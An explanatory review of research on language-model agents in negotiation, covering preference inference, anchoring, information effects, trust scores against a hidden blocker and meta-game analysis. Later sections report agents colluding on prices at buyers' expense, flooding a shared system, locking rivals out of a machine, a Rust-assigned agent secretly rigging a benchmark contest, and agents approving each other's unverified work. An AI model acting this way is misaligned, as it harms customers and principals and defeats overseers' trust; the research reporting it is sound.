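Suppose a buyer and a supplier negotiate a delivery date and a payment date. The buyer gets 70 points for the fastest delivery and 30 for the latest payment. The supplier gets 70 for the earliest payment and 30 for the slowest delivery. Dates in between earn points in proportion, and each side gets 30 points if the talks fail.

| Deal | Buyer | Supplier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
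| Both dates halfway | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Fastest delivery, earliest payment | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Fastest delivery, payment halfway | 85 | 35 | 120 |

The second deal is better for both sides than the first. To find it, each side only needs to know which issue matters more to the other.

The third deal can come about in two ways. A supplier that knows the buyer wants fast delivery may offer it at once and ask for nothing in return. Or a buyer that knows the supplier's exact points may see that 35 points is still better than the supplier's fallback, and hold out for that deal. Compared with the second deal, the buyer gains 15 points and the supplier loses 35. If the supplier refuses and the talks fail, each side ends up 40 points worse off than with the second deal. Knowledge can therefore lead an agent to give too much or demand too much, and experiments have found both.

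### Inferring what the others value

Agents that have to infer the other side's priorities from conversation often get them wrong. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 160 two-party negotiations over job offers and supplier contracts. Each negotiation covered five issues, and both sides wanted the same outcome on one of them. When asked later, the agents correctly named their partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Their estimates of the partner's acceptance threshold were off by an average of 22.9 points out of 100.

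The agents reached agreement in 96.2% of the negotiations, but only 0.7% of their deals were Pareto efficient. In 76.6% of deals, they missed the best outcome on the issue where their interests matched. A deal picked at random from those acceptable to both sides would have done about as well on both measures.

Some of the errors came from agents reading their own interests into the other side's words. Li and colleagues showed the same transcripts to a model that had taken no part in the talks and gave it its own score table. It correctly named the negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when its table matched that negotiator's, but only 51.6% when its table was inverted.

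Efficient deals are also rare in *From Chats to Markets*, where Claude's agreements came close to the efficient frontier in 21.2% of cases and GPT-5.4's in 14.5%.

In a larger group, an agent has several sets of priorities to infer. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, tested GPT-4.1 agents in a harder version of the six-party sports-park game, where only 21 of the 720 deals could pass and only three satisfied everyone. They compared three ways of estimating the other parties' scores:

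- The language model guessed the scores directly.
- A program kept a list of possible preferences for each party and raised the probability of those that fitted the party's offers.
- The same program also took account of the party's remarks, which the language model first turned into statements such as "prefers option 1 to option 2".

The table shows how often the final deal satisfied all six parties in 500 games per condition. The error is the mean squared difference between the lead party's estimates and the true scores.

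| Method | Error | Only the lead party estimates | All parties estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct guesses | 163 | 40% | 32% |
| Program using offers | 189 | 45% | 56% |
| Program using offers and remarks | 159 | 46% | 62% |

Without any of these methods, the figure was 37%. Konishi and colleagues suggest that the third method worked best because its estimates were accurate for every party. But accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, since the program that used only offers had the largest error and still did better than direct guesses. The program may have helped by carrying a consistent estimate from one turn to the next. The researchers measured agreement, not whether one party gains by knowing more than the others.

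### Informed agents that gave ground

Cosentino and colleagues told agents what the other side wanted, so the agents did not have to infer it. A buyer and a seller negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including the price, delivery date, model and warranty. Each agent's score was a weighted sum of the terms, with new random weights in every trial. An informed agent also received a list that sorted the other side's preferences into critical, important and flexible. The researchers prompted it to use the critical ones as leverage, never to concede them without getting something in return, and to offer the other side just enough to accept.

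The researchers ran 100 trials in each of four conditions with Qwen3-235B, a model from 2025. The table shows average scores over completed deals, on a scale where 0 is an agent's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal deal.

| Who was informed | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
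| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

In talks that reached agreement, informing the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.069, which is more than three standard errors. The seller's score fell by 0.044, which could be chance. If failed talks are included and scored as 0, the buyer's average barely changes (from 0.57 to 0.56) and the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31. In a repetition with DeepSeek-R1, talks failed about equally often in the two conditions, and informing the seller again raised the buyer's score, by 0.070. The seller did not benefit from being informed under either model.

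The informed agents seem to have taken in what they were told about the other side. Cosentino and colleagues used another language model to extract each agent's beliefs about the other side from its private reasoning. They counted a belief as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important attributes and the right direction. Informed buyers passed 70% accuracy by the middle of the talks, and one had listed the seller's top three priorities before anyone made an offer. Because those priorities were listed in the prompt, this is only weak evidence that agents can infer preferences for themselves. Uninformed agents were less accurate but still did better than chance.

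To find out what agents did with these beliefs, the researchers calculated two numbers each time an agent revised its offer:

c = Σ max(0, d_f Δ_f)

g = (1/K) Σ sign(θ_k) Δ_k

The first measures concessions. Δ_f is the change in the offer on term f, and d_f is +1 or −1 depending on which direction the agent believes the other side prefers. The sum covers the terms the agent mentioned when reasoning about the other side. The second, *own gain*, is the average change on the agent's K most important terms, with moves in the agent's favour counted as positive. θ_k is the agent's weight on a term.

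In the delivery example, suppose the supplier moves from the halfway date to the fastest delivery and leaves payment unchanged. Then c = 0.5 and g = (−0.5 + 0)/2 = −0.25. If it also asks for the earliest payment, g = (−0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0. That trade is worth 20 extra points to the supplier, but g is zero because it does not weight the issues by their value. An own gain near zero can therefore result from sensible bargaining, while a negative one is a stronger sign that the agent is conceding without getting anything in return.

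When agents made concessions, they usually gained almost nothing or lost. If only one side was informed, that side tended to get the least in return. Sellers generally moved towards what they thought the buyer wanted. DeepSeek buyers likewise moved towards what they thought the seller wanted, but Qwen buyers moved away from it.

The final contracts support this account. When the two sides preferred different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior did not get a higher price in return. Their average price differed by less than $1,000 from the average when the buyer gave way.

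The prompts may have encouraged some of this, because they told agents that making a deal was important and, from the sixteenth turn, to converge on terms. But buyers and sellers received the same advice, so it does not explain why sellers gave up more than buyers.

### The pull of the opening offer

An agent that has no plan for trading across issues can still react to the last number it saw. Psychologists call the pull of an initial figure on later judgements the *anchoring effect*. Cosentino and colleagues found that final terms follow opening figures more than they follow the parties' values, based on the prices in 123 car negotiations that ended with a sedan.

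That pattern could also arise without anchoring, because an opening offer can carry information. In the supply-contract game of Liang and Xu, buyers who expected high demand wanted larger orders from start to finish. When buyers opened, the correlation between the opening and final order quantity was 0.91 across all negotiations, but only 0.35 among high-demand buyers and 0.31 among low-demand buyers. Most of the overall correlation therefore came from mixing the two types. For payment, the correlation was 0.38 when the seller opened and 0.86 when the buyer did. The buyer-opened correlation stayed above 0.6 within each type, so anchoring could explain more of it.

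*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* provides stronger evidence. The researchers told some sellers to open above their target price and ran 322 two-party negotiations per condition, mostly with models from 2024. On a scale where 0 is the seller's minimum price and 1 is its target, GPT-4o sellers averaged 0.61 without the instruction and 0.98 with it. They still averaged 0.92 when the researchers warned the buyer about the tactic. In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller opened at $2,750 instead of $2,550, and the final price rose from $2,150 to $2,450.

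Reasoning helped buyers resist high opening offers. On a similar scale, buyers running on Qwen2.5 lost 0.41 points to this tactic, while buyers running on QwQ, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5, lost only 0.26. When the QwQ buyers knew about the tactic, their loss fell to zero.

The instruction to open high may also have made sellers firmer in later turns, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of the opening offer. A stricter test could have a program write the opening offer and leave the seller's prompt unchanged.

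### Stating a trade before each offer

Cosentino and colleagues tried to make agents bargain more strategically by requiring a plan before every offer. Each agent had to name a term it would concede, a term it wanted in return, and the exchange it would propose. They tested this in another 100 trials per condition.

The plans did not make deals more efficient. Among informed Qwen agents, the average distance to the nearest Pareto-efficient contract was 0.053 without plans and 0.058 with them. Talks failed in 13% of trials without plans and 20% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Information alone helped more, reducing the average distance from 0.084 to 0.053 among agents without plans.

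In one exchange, a buyer offered a 15% down payment if the seller would allow $7,000 for the buyer's old car. The seller offered to include accessories, but only if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each offer was sensible on its own, but the seller's undid the gain the buyer wanted. The buyer also needed to plan for the next turn by deciding whether to insist on the allowance and what to ask for if it gave way. An agent could keep such a plan in private notes carried from turn to turn, but it would still have to act on them, just as it has to act on its estimates of whom to trust.

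Weaker models can struggle to hold a position even when bargaining over a single price. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* describes a buyer that followed an offer with lower ones, which the researchers saw especially in small models such as GPT-4o-mini.

### When exact knowledge makes agents hold out

Informed car sellers asked for too little in return for what they gave, but Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, found that information can also make agents ask for too much. They tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in three games where each agent's goal was to maximise its own gain. In the main experiments, every model played against copies of itself.

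The researchers varied how much the agents knew about the other side. With the least information, each agent knew only its own values or costs. With *coarse* information, it also received a limited signal, such as a ranking of the other side's values. With *full* information, it received the other side's exact figures.

One of the games was an auction with three buyers and three sellers. Everyone submitted one price at the same time, without discussion. The program paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. If the bid was at least as high as the asking price, the pair traded at the midpoint. The table shows the share of the maximum possible gains each model realised across 30 markets.

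| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Nine of the ten models did worse with exact figures. The problem was that many bids were below the asking prices, not that the wrong buyers and sellers met. If every profitable pair had traded, each model would have realised more than 99% of the possible gains.

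A single pair is enough to see how this happens. Suppose the buyer values an item at 80 and the seller's cost is 40. If the buyer bids x below its value and the seller asks y above its cost, they trade only if

x + y ≤ 80 − 40 = 40

Suppose an item is worth 40 to the seller and 80 to the buyer, and each submits a price without consulting the other. They trade if each tries to gain 15, but if each tries to gain 25, they don't trade and lose the whole 40. An agent that doesn't know the other side's figure has reason to be cautious, because a greedy price might rule out a profitable trade. An agent that knows both figures knows how much there is to gain, but not how much the other side will claim. The problem resembles the game of chicken, since any price from 40 to 80 would work if both submitted it, but they have no chance to agree on one.

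The prices in the experiment fit this explanation. With exact figures, sellers set their asking prices further above their costs in all ten models, and buyers bid further below their values in nine. When every worthwhile trade offered a large gain, nine models completed fewer trades with exact figures. When at least one offered only a small gain, several models completed more, perhaps because the figures showed how little room there was to bargain. The researchers also tested six pairings of different models, instead of copies of one model, and exact figures lowered the gains in all six.

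In the second game, two agents exchanged resources over up to eight messages. With two resources, GPT-6 Sol agents realised 97.7% of the maximum total gain when they had rankings and 90.8% when they had exact values. With exact values, they made more counteroffers that raised their own gain but lowered the total. In markets that gave the second agent more opportunity to make such counteroffers, exact values raised its gain by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total and lowered its partner's by 22.5. The buyer in the delivery example also lowers the total when it gains 15 points and the supplier loses 35.

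Exact values mostly helped other models find better trades. Claude Sonnet 5's realised gains rose from 72.1% to 85.6%, and both of its agents benefited. With ten resources, where good exchanges are harder to find, nine of the ten models did better with exact values than with rankings.

The third game was a two-party negotiation over a single price. Exact figures often led to more agreements but less even ones. In talks of up to four messages, GPT-5.1's agreement rate rose from 70% to 93.3%. Erdogan and colleagues scored each agreement's balance as 4s(1 − s), where s is one side's share of the surplus. The average score fell from 0.84 to 0.24, roughly the change from a 70–30 split to a 94–6 split. A responder who sees a stingy final offer can still accept a small gain, whereas traders in the auction commit to their prices before seeing anyone else's. This may be why exact figures made deals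 more lopsided in the negotiation but prevented them in the auction.

### Why both findings can be true

The informed agents in the car negotiations received a ranked list, which is close to what Erdogan and colleagues call coarse information. A ranking helps two sides find good trades, and the combined score rose from 1.096 to 1.148 when both sides had one. However, a ranking does not show how close the other side is to walking away. The large losses in the auction came from replacing rankings with exact figures, which an agent can use to estimate how far it might push.

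Agents can also turn knowledge into a demand more easily in some games than in others. An auction trader only has to choose a price, while a car seller has to coordinate ten terms over many turns. When Erdogan and colleagues limited the price negotiation to one offer and one reply, a seller making the offer gained more in all ten models if it alone had exact figures than if both sides had only the coarse signal. When the buyer made the offer, giving the seller exact figures left its gain the same or lower in nine models. Information is most useful to an agent that can build it into an offer, rather than only accept or refuse one.

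The instructions and models differed too. The car prompts urged agents to reach a deal, whereas the price-negotiation prompt stated that agreement brought no reward of its own. The car negotiations used models from 2025, and most models in the later price-negotiation study were newer. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. A useful test would be to give car sellers the buyer's exact weights and walk-away point and change nothing else. If exact knowledge encourages agents to hold out, those sellers should demand more than sellers given only a ranking.

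A mediator can also use exact information without showing it to the bargainers. Erdogan and colleagues gave this role to a third copy of the model in the resource game and told it to maximise the total gain. It proposed one trade, which each agent privately accepted or rejected. The mediator did best with exact values and came close to the maximum gain, while agents bargaining directly in the same markets did better with rankings. Keeping the values private may not fully explain the mediator's success, because its goal and procedure also differed from the bargainers'. The neutral model in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) instead has to learn each side's interests from a short conversation.

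## Obstruction, collusion and trust in groups of agents

An agent may know what the other parties value and still misjudge whether they want a deal at all. Some parties do better if the talks fail, for example because they expect to negotiate with someone more generous next year. When a deal needs nearly everyone's vote, one such party can block it.

### Why a blocker looks like a tough bargainer

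A party that wants no deal rejects offers, asks for more and concedes slowly, but so does an honest party that hopes for better terms. Glozman, Barak-Corren and Yaniv (2013), in *False Negotiations*, tested whether people can tell the two apart. Nineteen pairs of students spent a week negotiating a government grant for a company's expansion. In nine pairs, the company's side learned that a more generous official would soon take over, so its best strategy was to avoid a deal while keeping the talks going. Two of these nine pairs reached agreement, compared with nine of the ten pairs in which the company was sincere.

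The insincere companies made about half as many remarks about the terms (8.0 compared with 16.6) and blamed outside constraints more often (3.0 times compared with 0.4). They also spoke more than twice as often about the value of cooperation. Afterwards, the students playing the government rated how much the company had wanted no agreement, on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave insincere companies an average of 2.22 and sincere ones 2.00. With so few pairs, the study could have missed a moderate difference. However, five of the nine pairs with an insincere company talked until time ran out, even though the government would have earned more by breaking off.

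Glozman and colleagues argue that an accumulation of signs can identify such a party, but no single sign can. Suppose an honest hard bargainer rejects 75% of proposals, a blocker rejects 95%, and an observer initially thinks the two equally likely. One rejection raises the probability of a blocker only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.75), or 56%. Nine rejections in a row raise it to 89%, but only if each is independent evidence. Within a single negotiation they may not be, because an honest party whose threshold is above everything on offer will reject all nine proposals for the same reason. A new negotiation over different issues gives an honest party another chance to accept something.

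Repeated meetings also give parties a reason to behave well, since others will remember what they did. In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) call this effect the "shadow of the future", a term they take from the political scientist Robert Axelrod. They add that a party can use a good reputation to cheat. For example, three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805, and two of them had good ratings built partly through honest sales.

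Suspicion can make agreement less likely even when nobody is obstructing. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a number that none of them had a stake in. Groups running on Qwen3-14B succeeded 75.4% of the time when they were told in their prompts that everyone was honest, and 59.1% when they were told that some agents might be malicious, although none were. When the researchers added disruptive agents, the groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on a wrong number.

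Computer scientists have long known that a group of at least 3B + 1 members, using a suitable procedure, can reach agreement even if B of them misbehave, so a group of four can withstand one misbehaving member. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that groups of language models fail to agree even when the number of misbehaving members is well below this limit, and that adding classical rule-based filters to the agents restores agreement. Bargainers have a harder task because they must agree on a deal that is also good enough for each of them.

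### Twenty games with a hidden blocker

In October 2026, Sarker and colleagues published TASMAN, a five-party game built to test whether agents can learn whom to trust over repeated negotiations. In the first game, a firm called SkyDrop Logistics wants permits for street-side freight hubs in Chicago. It negotiates five issues with the city's transport department, a privacy coalition, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety board.

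The safety board is the blocker, because it gets more than 100 points if the talks fail and no deal can give a party more than 100. Its prompt instructs it to hide this behind a plausible public position and suggests voting with the majority when its own vote would not change the outcome. Some adversaries in the one-off six-party games of Abdelnabi and colleagues stood out because their proposals were extreme, but the safety board has to stay credible over many games.

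The other four parties are all instructed to get the highest score they can for themselves. The coalition and the guild are general agents, which readily accept a deal once it clears their threshold and protects their main priorities. SkyDrop and the transport department are hard bargainers, which hold out for more.

A deal needs four of the five votes. Since the blocker can always reject it, the four honest parties must all agree. Only 8 to 10 of the 1,024 possible deals meet all four of their thresholds, and the parties have 15 rounds to find one.

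SkyDrop's scores show how a hard bargainer can risk more than it stands to gain. Its first choice on environmental controls is worth 44 points and its second is worth 27, so holding out for the first could gain it 17. A deal with the second choice and SkyDrop's favourite option on every other issue is worth 83 points, which is 21 above its threshold of 62. If the talks fail, it loses those 21 points.

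The same parties play 20 games in a row, with new scores each time. Sarker and colleagues ran each series 10 times, for 200 games per condition. They also wrote a second set of games with one hard bargainer and three general agents. Its scores also differ, so comparing the two sets does not isolate the effect of removing a hard bargainer.

### Three ways to form trust

Agents do not see the transcripts of earlier games. All they carry forward is a private trust score between 0 and 1 for each other party, which starts at 0.5. After each game, they read the public record and update the scores by one of three methods:

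- In the free-form method, the agent rates each party by criteria of its own choosing. Agents gave about three quarters of the weight to consistency and willingness to compromise.
- In the rubric method, the agent calculates five figures, such as how often a party was one of exactly two that rejected a deal, and chooses how to weight them.
- In the beta method, the agent only counts good and bad conduct, and a program turns the counts into a score.

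In the first two methods, the new trust score is 70% of the old one plus 30% of the rating for the latest game. The beta method adapts the formula of Jøsang and Ismail. If a party has behaved well r times and badly s times, its score is

trust = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The score is the mean of a Beta distribution, which describes how uncertain an observer should be about the probability that the party will behave well next time. It is 0.5 with no observations and 0.8 after seven good observations and one bad one.

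In TASMAN, the program divides each game's counts by their total, so that a game with twenty incidents weighs no more than a game with one. It also applies a forgetting factor, which Jøsang and Ismail had proposed, and multiplies all older evidence by 0.9 after each game, so that it gradually fades. Suppose an agent reports the following about another party:

| Game | Reported conduct | r | s | Trust |
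|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 good, 1 bad | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.75 / 3 = 0.58 |
| 2 | 2 bad | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.9 × 0.25 + 1 = 1.225 | 1.675 / 3.9 = 0.43 |
| 3 | Nothing notable | 0.61 | 1.10 | 1.61 / 3.71 = 0.43 |

The beta method counts it as bad conduct when an agent demands an option, refuses it once someone offers it and then demands it again. Standing firm and rejecting offers do not count. An honest hard bargainer has little reason to reverse itself like this, but a blocker may have to once the others meet its stated demands. The rubric's figure for rejected deals cannot distinguish a hard bargainer from a blocker. If SkyDrop and the safety board together cause a deal to fail, both get the same blame.

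### Finding the blocker

The main tests used Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast in their reasoning modes, with all five parties on the same model. An honest agent counted as identifying the blocker if it trusted the blocker less than each of the other three parties. By the fifth game, honest agents did so in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, compared with the 25% expected from ranking the parties at random.

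The free-form method and the rubric each worked well with only one of the two models. Across all 20 games with two hard bargainers, the free-form method identified the blocker about 98% of the time with Gemini but only 75% to 89% with Grok. The rubric identified it 74% to 77% of the time with Gemini and 96% to 97% with Grok. The beta method identified it 89% to 96% of the time across both models.

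Many errors came from confusing hard bargaining with obstruction. When Gemini agents using the rubric voted on a proposal from a party they distrusted, that party was usually an honest hard bargainer. Grok agents using the free-form method sometimes made the opposite mistake. In one condition, hard bargainers gave the blocker an average trust score of 0.56, while general agents gave it 0.31. The agents' private notes suggest that hard bargainers often saw the blocker's steady rejection as reliability, while general agents saw it as inflexibility.

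Some models are also harder to identify as blockers. In tests with the free-form method, agents identified a Gemini blocker 97% to 99% of the time and a Grok blocker 89% to 96% of the time.

Newer models may be better at noticing unreliable parties without any formal method. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a test in which an agent chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent had no warning that any scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie eventually contradicted an honest report, but bargainers cannot check another party's private scores this way.

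### The trust-agreement gap

Sarker and colleagues gave some agents only their trust scores and a definition of trust. Others also received advice on using the scores. The researchers told them that a tolerable deal supported by parties they trust is probably close to the best available. They also told them that a distrusted party may reject any deal, and that because a deal can survive only one rejection, a proposer should satisfy everyone else. The table shows the share of games that ended in agreement, with the range across the three methods.

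| Model and honest parties | No trust scores | Scores only | Scores and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 41.0–46.5% | 50.5–53.5% |
| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 35.5–45.0% | 58.0–68.5% |
| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 47.0–53.0% | 45.0–50.5% |
| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 43.0–48.5% | 42.5–52.5% |

Scores alone never raised agreement significantly. With advice, Grok's agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points. Gemini's rose by at most 16 points, and none of its changes was significant in games with two hard bargainers, although its free-form scores were the most accurate.

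The advice might have helped even without accurate scores, because it explains how the voting rule works. To check, the researchers gave Grok agents the same advice but with meaningless scores. In games with one hard bargainer, agreement was 49.0% when every score was fixed at 0.5 and 55.5% when the scores were random, compared with 68.5% with the free-form scores. At least 13 points of the 23-point gain therefore seem to depend on knowing whom to trust. The other 10 could be due to chance, since agreement was not significantly higher with random scores than with no scores.

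Sarker and colleagues call the unused value of trust the *trust-agreement gap*. For a given model and a given set of trust scores, it is

gap = highest agreement rate possible under any instruction for using the scores − actual agreement rate

Nobody can test every instruction, but any instruction that raises agreement shows that the gap is at least as large as the increase. The researchers took the scores that Grok agents had formed without advice and gave them to Grok agents with advice. In games with one hard bargainer, agreement rose from 35.5% to 66.0% with the beta scores, so the gap was at least 30.5 percentage points. Better use of the same scores would have avoided almost half of the failures (30.5 / 64.5). The gap was at least 28.0 points with the rubric and 16.5 with the free-form method. With two hard bargainers, agreement rose by only 3.5 to 8.0 points, which could be due to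 chance.

The 30.5-point increase overstates what trust added. Agents with beta scores and no advice agreed less often than agents with no scores (35.5% compared with 45.5%), so 10 points of the increase only offset that difference. The gain over having no scores was 20.5 points.

In games with two hard bargainers, most failures with Gemini and up to 48% with Grok included an honest party's proposal that cleared all four honest thresholds. These proposals failed because one hard bargainer rejected them along with the blocker. That hard bargainer had usually identified the blocker, but its private reasoning mentioned that the blocker's rejection made its own vote decisive in only 0.8% of cases.

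Trust scores and advice did change the proposals. Agents given no trust scores designed at most 13% of their proposals to pass without the blocker's vote. The share was 19% to 37% with scores alone and 41% to 52% with both.

Closing the gap does not always benefit the parties, because the gap is defined by how often they agree, regardless of the terms. Telling agents to accept anything a trusted party proposes could raise the agreement rate but lower everyone's score. With Grok, the honest parties' average gain above their thresholds instead rose by 43% and 45% in the two conditions where agreement rose by 23 points.

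### Agreements below a party's threshold

Other models in the same study reached many bad agreements, in which a party accepted less than its own threshold. The table covers games with two hard bargainers and no trust scores. Its last column shows how far above its threshold the average honest party finished, counting failed talks as zero.

| Model | Games with an agreement | Agreements that were bad | Games with a sound agreement | Average gain in points |
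|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% | 94.0% | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% | 81.5% | 16.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, reasoning | 47.0% | 0% | 47.0% | 8.6 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, reasoning | 41.5% | 0% | 41.5% | 7.8 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, no reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% | 36.0% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, no reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% | 32.0% | 4.8 |

GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning reached agreement in 199 of 200 games, but in 135 of them (67.8%) a party accepted less than it would have had without a deal. It had the highest agreement rate in the table and the lowest rate of sound agreements. Gemini agents failed to agree in more than half of their games but gained almost twice as much for their principals on average.

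Every agent had its exact scores and threshold in its prompt, so a lack of information cannot explain the bad agreements. The same model accepted far fewer bad deals when it could reason first, which suggests that it probably accepted some of them because it failed to add up the points. The least capable models in Liang and Xu's two-party supply game made similar mistakes. When an agent accepts such a deal, its principal bears the loss, and a report that the talks succeeded would not reveal it.

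### Sellers that agree at the buyers' expense

An agreement can also benefit everyone who makes it while harming people outside it. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game in which they sold to the public. All paid the same wholesale price of 10, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. The game was a form of Bertrand competition, in which buyers go to the cheapest seller.

Suppose three sellers offer an item that costs them 10 each to supply, and 90 buyers will each pay up to 16 for one. If all three sellers charge 16, each sells 30 items and earns 180. A seller that cuts its price to 15 takes every buyer and earns 450, until the others undercut it. Competition can push the price down almost to 10, where no seller earns much. If the sellers all stay at 16, they earn 540 between them, which is the amount the buyers pay above cost.

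When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Anthropic classes this matching as collusion, but it is weaker evidence than an explicit agreement, because sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price if competition drove their prices down to cost. Any price above the competitive level would benefit the sellers at the buyers' expense, but Anthropic gives no figures for the sellers' profits or the buyers' losses.

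Earlier research also found that two language-model sellers can reach prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages, when they see only the market's history. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) builds on this finding. Repeated meetings help a group identify a blocker, but they can also keep collusion going. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) found that pairs of agents that had learned to approve each other's unverified work mostly continued after the reward for doing so ended, and stopped when their memory was wiped.

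### Agents with incompatible instructions

Agents can also harm one another without colluding or being told to obstruct. Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The agents, which could talk to one another, all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, sharply reducing everyone's reward. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. They flooded it with requests, up to 30 times a second, to get their own jobs through. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted only 117 jobs, so almost none of the agents' work got through.

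The most serious conflict came from three agents whose instructions could not all be carried out. Each had to rewrite the back end of the same service in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. All three ran on the same Claude model. Anthropic ran 120 trials of up to four hours with each model.

Whichever model they ran on, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's programs, disguised their own and locked one another out of the shared machine. They had mistaken conflicting instructions for hostility, the opposite error from that of the students in the grant negotiation, who failed to notice real obstruction.

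Anthropic classified the conflicts by whether they ended by force, with one agent locking out the rest, by all but one agent giving up, or by a truce, in which the agents agreed to stand down or settle the matter some other way. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. But Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, so greater capability did not simply make agents more peaceful.

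An agent that won by force completed its own task but left the people behind the other two agents worse off. A truce stopped the damage, and in many cases the agents removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide. But in several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the matter themselves with a contest to see which programming language produced the fastest program. The agent assigned Rust proposed tests that looked neutral but were likely to favour Rust, and in its private reasoning it warned itself not to appear to have chosen them for that reason. The other two agents lost and gave up their tasks, so the agreement ended the conflict but left two of the three instructions unfulfilled. The same risk arises when teams of agents serve different users.

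## Predicting what a mixed group will agree on

A principal who sends an agent into a negotiation rarely knows which models and prompts the other parties have chosen, but the best choice of agent depends on them. An aggressive agent, for example, may do well among agents that concede and badly among others like itself. Researchers study this choice as a *meta-game*, in which each player picks an agent and the payoffs come from running the agents against one another. They can use it to forecast which agents people will settle on and how often the negotiations will fail. The forecast holds only for negotiations that work like the test runs, and small changes to the setup can turn near-certain failure into near-certain agreement.

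### How to build a meta-game

The method comes from *empirical game-theoretic analysis*. Researchers developed it in the early 2000s for auctions and markets that are too complicated to solve on paper, as Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald recount in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2024). One early study used it to explain why a 2003 tournament of trading programs was prone to ruinous price cutting. For bargaining agents, the steps are:

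1. Choose the agents to compare. Each can be a model, a prompt or a pairing of the two.
2. Run every combination of agents many times, rotating them through the roles if the roles differ.
3. Average each agent's payoff in each combination to get a payoff table.
4. Find the equilibria, which are mixtures of agents where nobody would gain by switching to another agent on the list.
5. Run a new agent against the equilibrium mixture. If it earns more than the agents already there, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

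The most a player could gain by switching is its *regret*, so regret is zero in an equilibrium.

Wellman and colleagues describe three programs that bid for three items in turn. Each program bids a fixed fraction of what the next item would add to the value of its holdings: 30%, 50% or 70%. In 10,000 simulations of each combination, the only equilibrium was for all three to bid 30%, which earned them 51.5 each. A bidder that switched to 50% earned 44.2, and one that switched to 70% earned 28.9. A newcomer that bid 40% earned 50.5, so it would have done better by bidding 30%. A bidder might still have gained by switching to 20%, because the equilibrium rules out only the alternatives that the researchers simulated, and they did not simulate that one.

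Step 2 becomes expensive as groups grow. With k agents to choose from and n interchangeable seats, the number of different groups is

(n + k − 1)! / (n! (k − 1)!)

If an agent can appear more than once, ten agents make 55 pairs but 2,002 groups of five. If each of the five seats has its own role, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 arrangements. Each combination also needs many runs. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, compared ten open-weight models in one-round, two-party games. They needed about 150 runs per pairing before further runs stopped revealing new differences between models. At that rate, testing all 2,002 groups would take about 300,000 negotiations.

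Researchers can often avoid running most of the possible groups. To check whether five copies of one agent form an equilibrium, they need to run only that group and the nine groups that replace one copy with another agent.

### Tough and yielding agents

Suppose two parties bargain over 10 points, and each can send a tough agent or a yielding one. The table shows what a party gets.

| Its own agent | Against a tough agent | Against a yielding agent |
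|---|---|---|
| Tough | 0 | 7 |
| Yielding | 3 | 5 |

Neither a group of all yielding agents nor a group of all tough agents is an equilibrium, because a party can gain by switching. If everyone sends yielding agents, each party gets 5, but a party that switches to a tough agent gets 7. If everyone sends tough agents, nobody gets anything, but a party that switches to a yielding agent gets 3.

Let x be the share of tough agents, and suppose that agents meet at random. The average payoffs are

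tough: 7(1 − x)

yielding: 3x + 5(1 − x) = 5 − 2x

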